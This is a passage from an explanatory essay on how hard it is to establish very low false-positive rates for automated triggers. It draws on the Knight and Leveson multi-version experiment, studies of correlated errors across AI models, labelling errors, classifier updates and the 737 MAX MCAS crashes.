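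P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer calculates a false-positive rate of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the calculation is wrong, in which case the rate is 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in a million (1% of 1 in 10,000), so the overall estimate should be about 1 in a million. Refining the calculation to give 1 in a trillion would barely change that estimate.

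For the invented service, an overall rate of 1 in a million means an expected 1,000 wrongful reports a day. That figure combines a 99% chance of about one report a day with a 1% chance of 100,000, so a day with about 1,000 is unlikely. A short test of 100,000 messages can distinguish the two cases, because if the rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no false positives would be only 1 in 22,000. But if the flaw in the argument had raised the rate to 1 in a million instead, the same test would probably miss it, and the overall rate would still be about ten times the calculated one.

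Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical journals suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true share of flawed arguments is probably higher. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into an inadequate theory, a model that leaves something out, and a mistake in the calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of the second kind. Its designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

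A 1999 safety analysis put the chance that a particle collider in New York would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion a year. The analysis has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the analysis would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk it calculated. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. The safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but nobody could have observed the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected bound was even lower, at 1 in a trillion a year, so the flaw did no harm, but the operators had not known that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, which are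 vastly smaller than the chance of an error in any human argument.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so a flaw in the argument is unlikely to mean that the true risk is lower. The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), which they admit is usually a guess. In the example, changing that guess from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million would reduce the total from 1 in a million to 2 in a billion.

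One remedy is to add arguments that do not depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and they fail independently, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. The developer's overall estimate then falls from 1 in a million to about 1 in 90 million. A safety review for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments in this way. But two arguments can share a mistake, for example if both rely on the same traffic sample.

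### Redundant checks that fail together

Developers often use the same reasoning for equipment. If two checks must both approve an irreversible action, and each errs on one benign input in 100,000, multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10 billion. A *common-cause failure* breaks that calculation, for example when a power fault silences every mode of an aircraft's transponder at once, as probably happened to the Tornado. If a share β of each check's errors comes from causes that defeat all the checks, the joint rate for two checks is

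β × f + ((1 − β) × f)².

| Share of errors with a common cause | Joint rate, two checks | Joint rate, three checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a quadrillion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

At 1%, the joint rate is a thousand times higher than multiplication suggests. A third check with the same weakness adds almost nothing.

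Proving that β, the fraction of one check's errors that the other shares, is small enough takes as much testing as measuring the joint rate directly. If each check makes one error per 100,000 inputs, a joint rate near 1 in 10 billion requires a β of about 1 in 100,000 or less. By the rule of three, a developer would need to observe 300,000 errors by one check, none of them shared by the other. Collecting that many errors takes 30 billion inputs, the same number needed to rule out a joint rate above 1 in 10 billion without any theory about independence.

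*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example with programs that vote. Each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate several hundred times too low.

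### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that they had reason to trust.

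Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But on some inputs as many as eight versions failed together, and the results ruled out independent failures at the 99% confidence level. When versions voted in groups of three, the groups failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000. That was 17 times lower than the rate for a single version, but independent failures would have given about 1.5 in a million, 27 times lower still. An error in any of 241 outputs, most of them intermediate results, counted as a failure, so these are not rates of mistaken launches.

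Algirdas Avizienis, who had championed the voting method, and several of his former students blamed the experiment, calling its programming casual and its testing inadequate. They said that their own, more disciplined studies had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their versions failed less often than those in the critics' studies that reported failure rates, and that they could find no evidence that the critics' main study had tested independence. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, a team that included one of the critics also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Better methods might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no measurements showing that they did.

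Knight and Leveson also found that versions of a program could fail on the same input because of different faults in unrelated parts of the code. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so two programs may not fail independently even if a review finds no mistake in common.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used the original specification with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although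 a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. An average of 131 is almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, because 31% of all groups would then contain at least two of the 18, and voting would not prevent those groups from failing on these inputs.

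Model failures are also correlated in other programming tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five solutions came from one model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt had much less effect than changing the model.

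Choosing better models may not make their errors more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may be because a weak model's vote counted as much as a strong model's.

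Those percentages do not translate directly into a joint false-positive rate. When the only choices are "report" and "ignore", two wrong models always agree, so the developer needs to know how often both are wrong on the same benign input. The correlation between their errors gives a closer estimate. If two triggers each have a small false-positive rate f and their errors have correlation ρ, their joint rate is about ρ × f. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Two triggers with a correlation of 0.77 would share about three-quarters of their false positives, so adding the second would remove only about a quarter. The forecasting figure is probably too high for triggers, because an event nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for every model.

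None of these studies measured false positives as rare as 1 in 100,000, but they give a developer good reason not to assume by default that two checks make errors independently. A second check that uses different information, such as a rescuer feeling for a pulse, is likely to share fewer errors with the first than a second model reading the same message would. The developer still has to measure how many errors the two checks share.

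### Wrong labels

Counting false positives requires someone to decide which inputs were benign. When false positives are very rare, mistakes in those decisions can outnumber them. Suppose reviewers check all of the invented service's triggers but mislabel 1% of the 90 correct ones each day as false positives. This adds about 0.9 false positives a day to the count, which nearly doubles the estimate if the true rate is 1 in a billion per message and makes it about 90 times too high if the true rate is 1 in 100 billion.

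Wrongly approving a report is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one because it hides a false positive. When a classifier flags a murder plan from a novel, a reviewer who reads the passage out of context may make the same error and approve the report. A second reviewer would find most false positives that the first missed at random, but not those caused by passages that mislead everyone who reads them. These shared errors make the recorded rate too low, however many messages the company tests.

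Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. Gallifant and colleagues asked 17 research staff to label side effects in clinical notes with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, agreement on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall accuracy on severity did not change detectably. The increase in agreement may be largely due to the staff seeing the same suggestions.

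Using a second AI model to label the test data has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. If a labelling model makes the same mistake on 60% of a trigger's false positives, the test will count only the other 40%. Knight and Leveson's trusted 28th program carried the same risk, since they could not have detected a fault common to all 28. They considered such a fault very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their conclusion, whereas it would weaken a developer's claim of a low false-positive rate.

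The company can have people label a random mix of messages without knowing whether the trigger flagged them, and it can compare its reports with what police later found. But police findings take months and may leave the question open; for example, a search that finds no weapon does not prove that the sender planned nothing.

### Updates

Retraining can change every score, so the old version's record of no false positives doesn't bound the new version's false-positive rate. If a service needs a month of traffic to support its bound and also updates its classifier every month, it will replace each version just as it finishes collecting the evidence for it.

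Each new version needs its own test, but the company can reuse old messages. It can store a large sample of traffic and run each version on it, which may take hours instead of a month. This works only if the developers have not used those messages to train or adjust the new version, and the sample becomes less representative as it ages. The company should store inputs exactly as they arrive, because a change of file format was enough to make every scan look obstructed to the kidney software.

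The company can also keep the old version running and send a report only when both versions flag a message. The combined false-positive rate cannot exceed the old version's, because every reported message is one the old version flagged. The old bound therefore holds from the first day, provided that the traffic has not changed. But the combination misses any harmful message that only the new version catches, so the update can reduce false positives but cannot improve detection until the new version has its own track record.

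### What happens after a false trigger

A false-positive rate that is acceptable for the harm a developer expects can be far too high for the harm that follows. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down during manual flight with the flaps up if a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false positive was an activation when the true angle was safe. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as its first safety issue with the design.

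*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, records that Boeing classed erroneous activation as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The FAA allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a failure that could destroy the aircraft.

That class depended on what pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would immediately notice the movement of the stabilizer (the movable surface on the tail), counter it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing had pilots try this in a simulator, but the test moved the stabilizer without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement in reality. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings that the airspeed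 and altitude readings disagree.

On October 29, 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these movements, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely. On March 10, 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees. Flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. They then apparently switched it back on, MCAS activated again, and the crash killed 157 people.

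If MCAS activated by mistake once in 100,000 flight hours, pilots could fail to recover at most once in 10,000 activations to keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion hours. Two crashes would then be expected only after about 20,000 activations and 2 billion flight hours. The 737 MAX, a new model, had two crashes after flying only a tiny fraction of those hours. Either erroneous activations were far more common than the hazard class allowed, or pilots failed far more often than Boeing assumed, or both.

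AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The NTSB stressed that its report examined those assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions. Repeating a test after an update gives little protection if the test still omits the conditions that matter. Boeing had revised MCAS in March 2016, repeated the simulator evaluation and left the hazard class unchanged.

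The board recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and improve designs or training where necessary. Estimating the pilots' error rate is harder. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry concluded that no method existed for calculating it for a particular design. Showing by experiment that crews fail less than once in 10,000 times would require testing 30,000 unprepared crews without a failure. Relying less on the crew is easier. The two sensors disagreed by at least 20 degrees on all three flights, so disabling MCAS whenever they disagreed widely would have prevented the activations.

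The invented service makes a similar assumption if it expects police to check a report calmly before acting on it. Officers who receive a name, an address and a warning of a planned killing may arrive with weapons drawn. Shadow operation cannot test how police respond, because it sends no reports. The company could run exercises with the police, but officers who know a report is fake may respond differently from those who think it is real.
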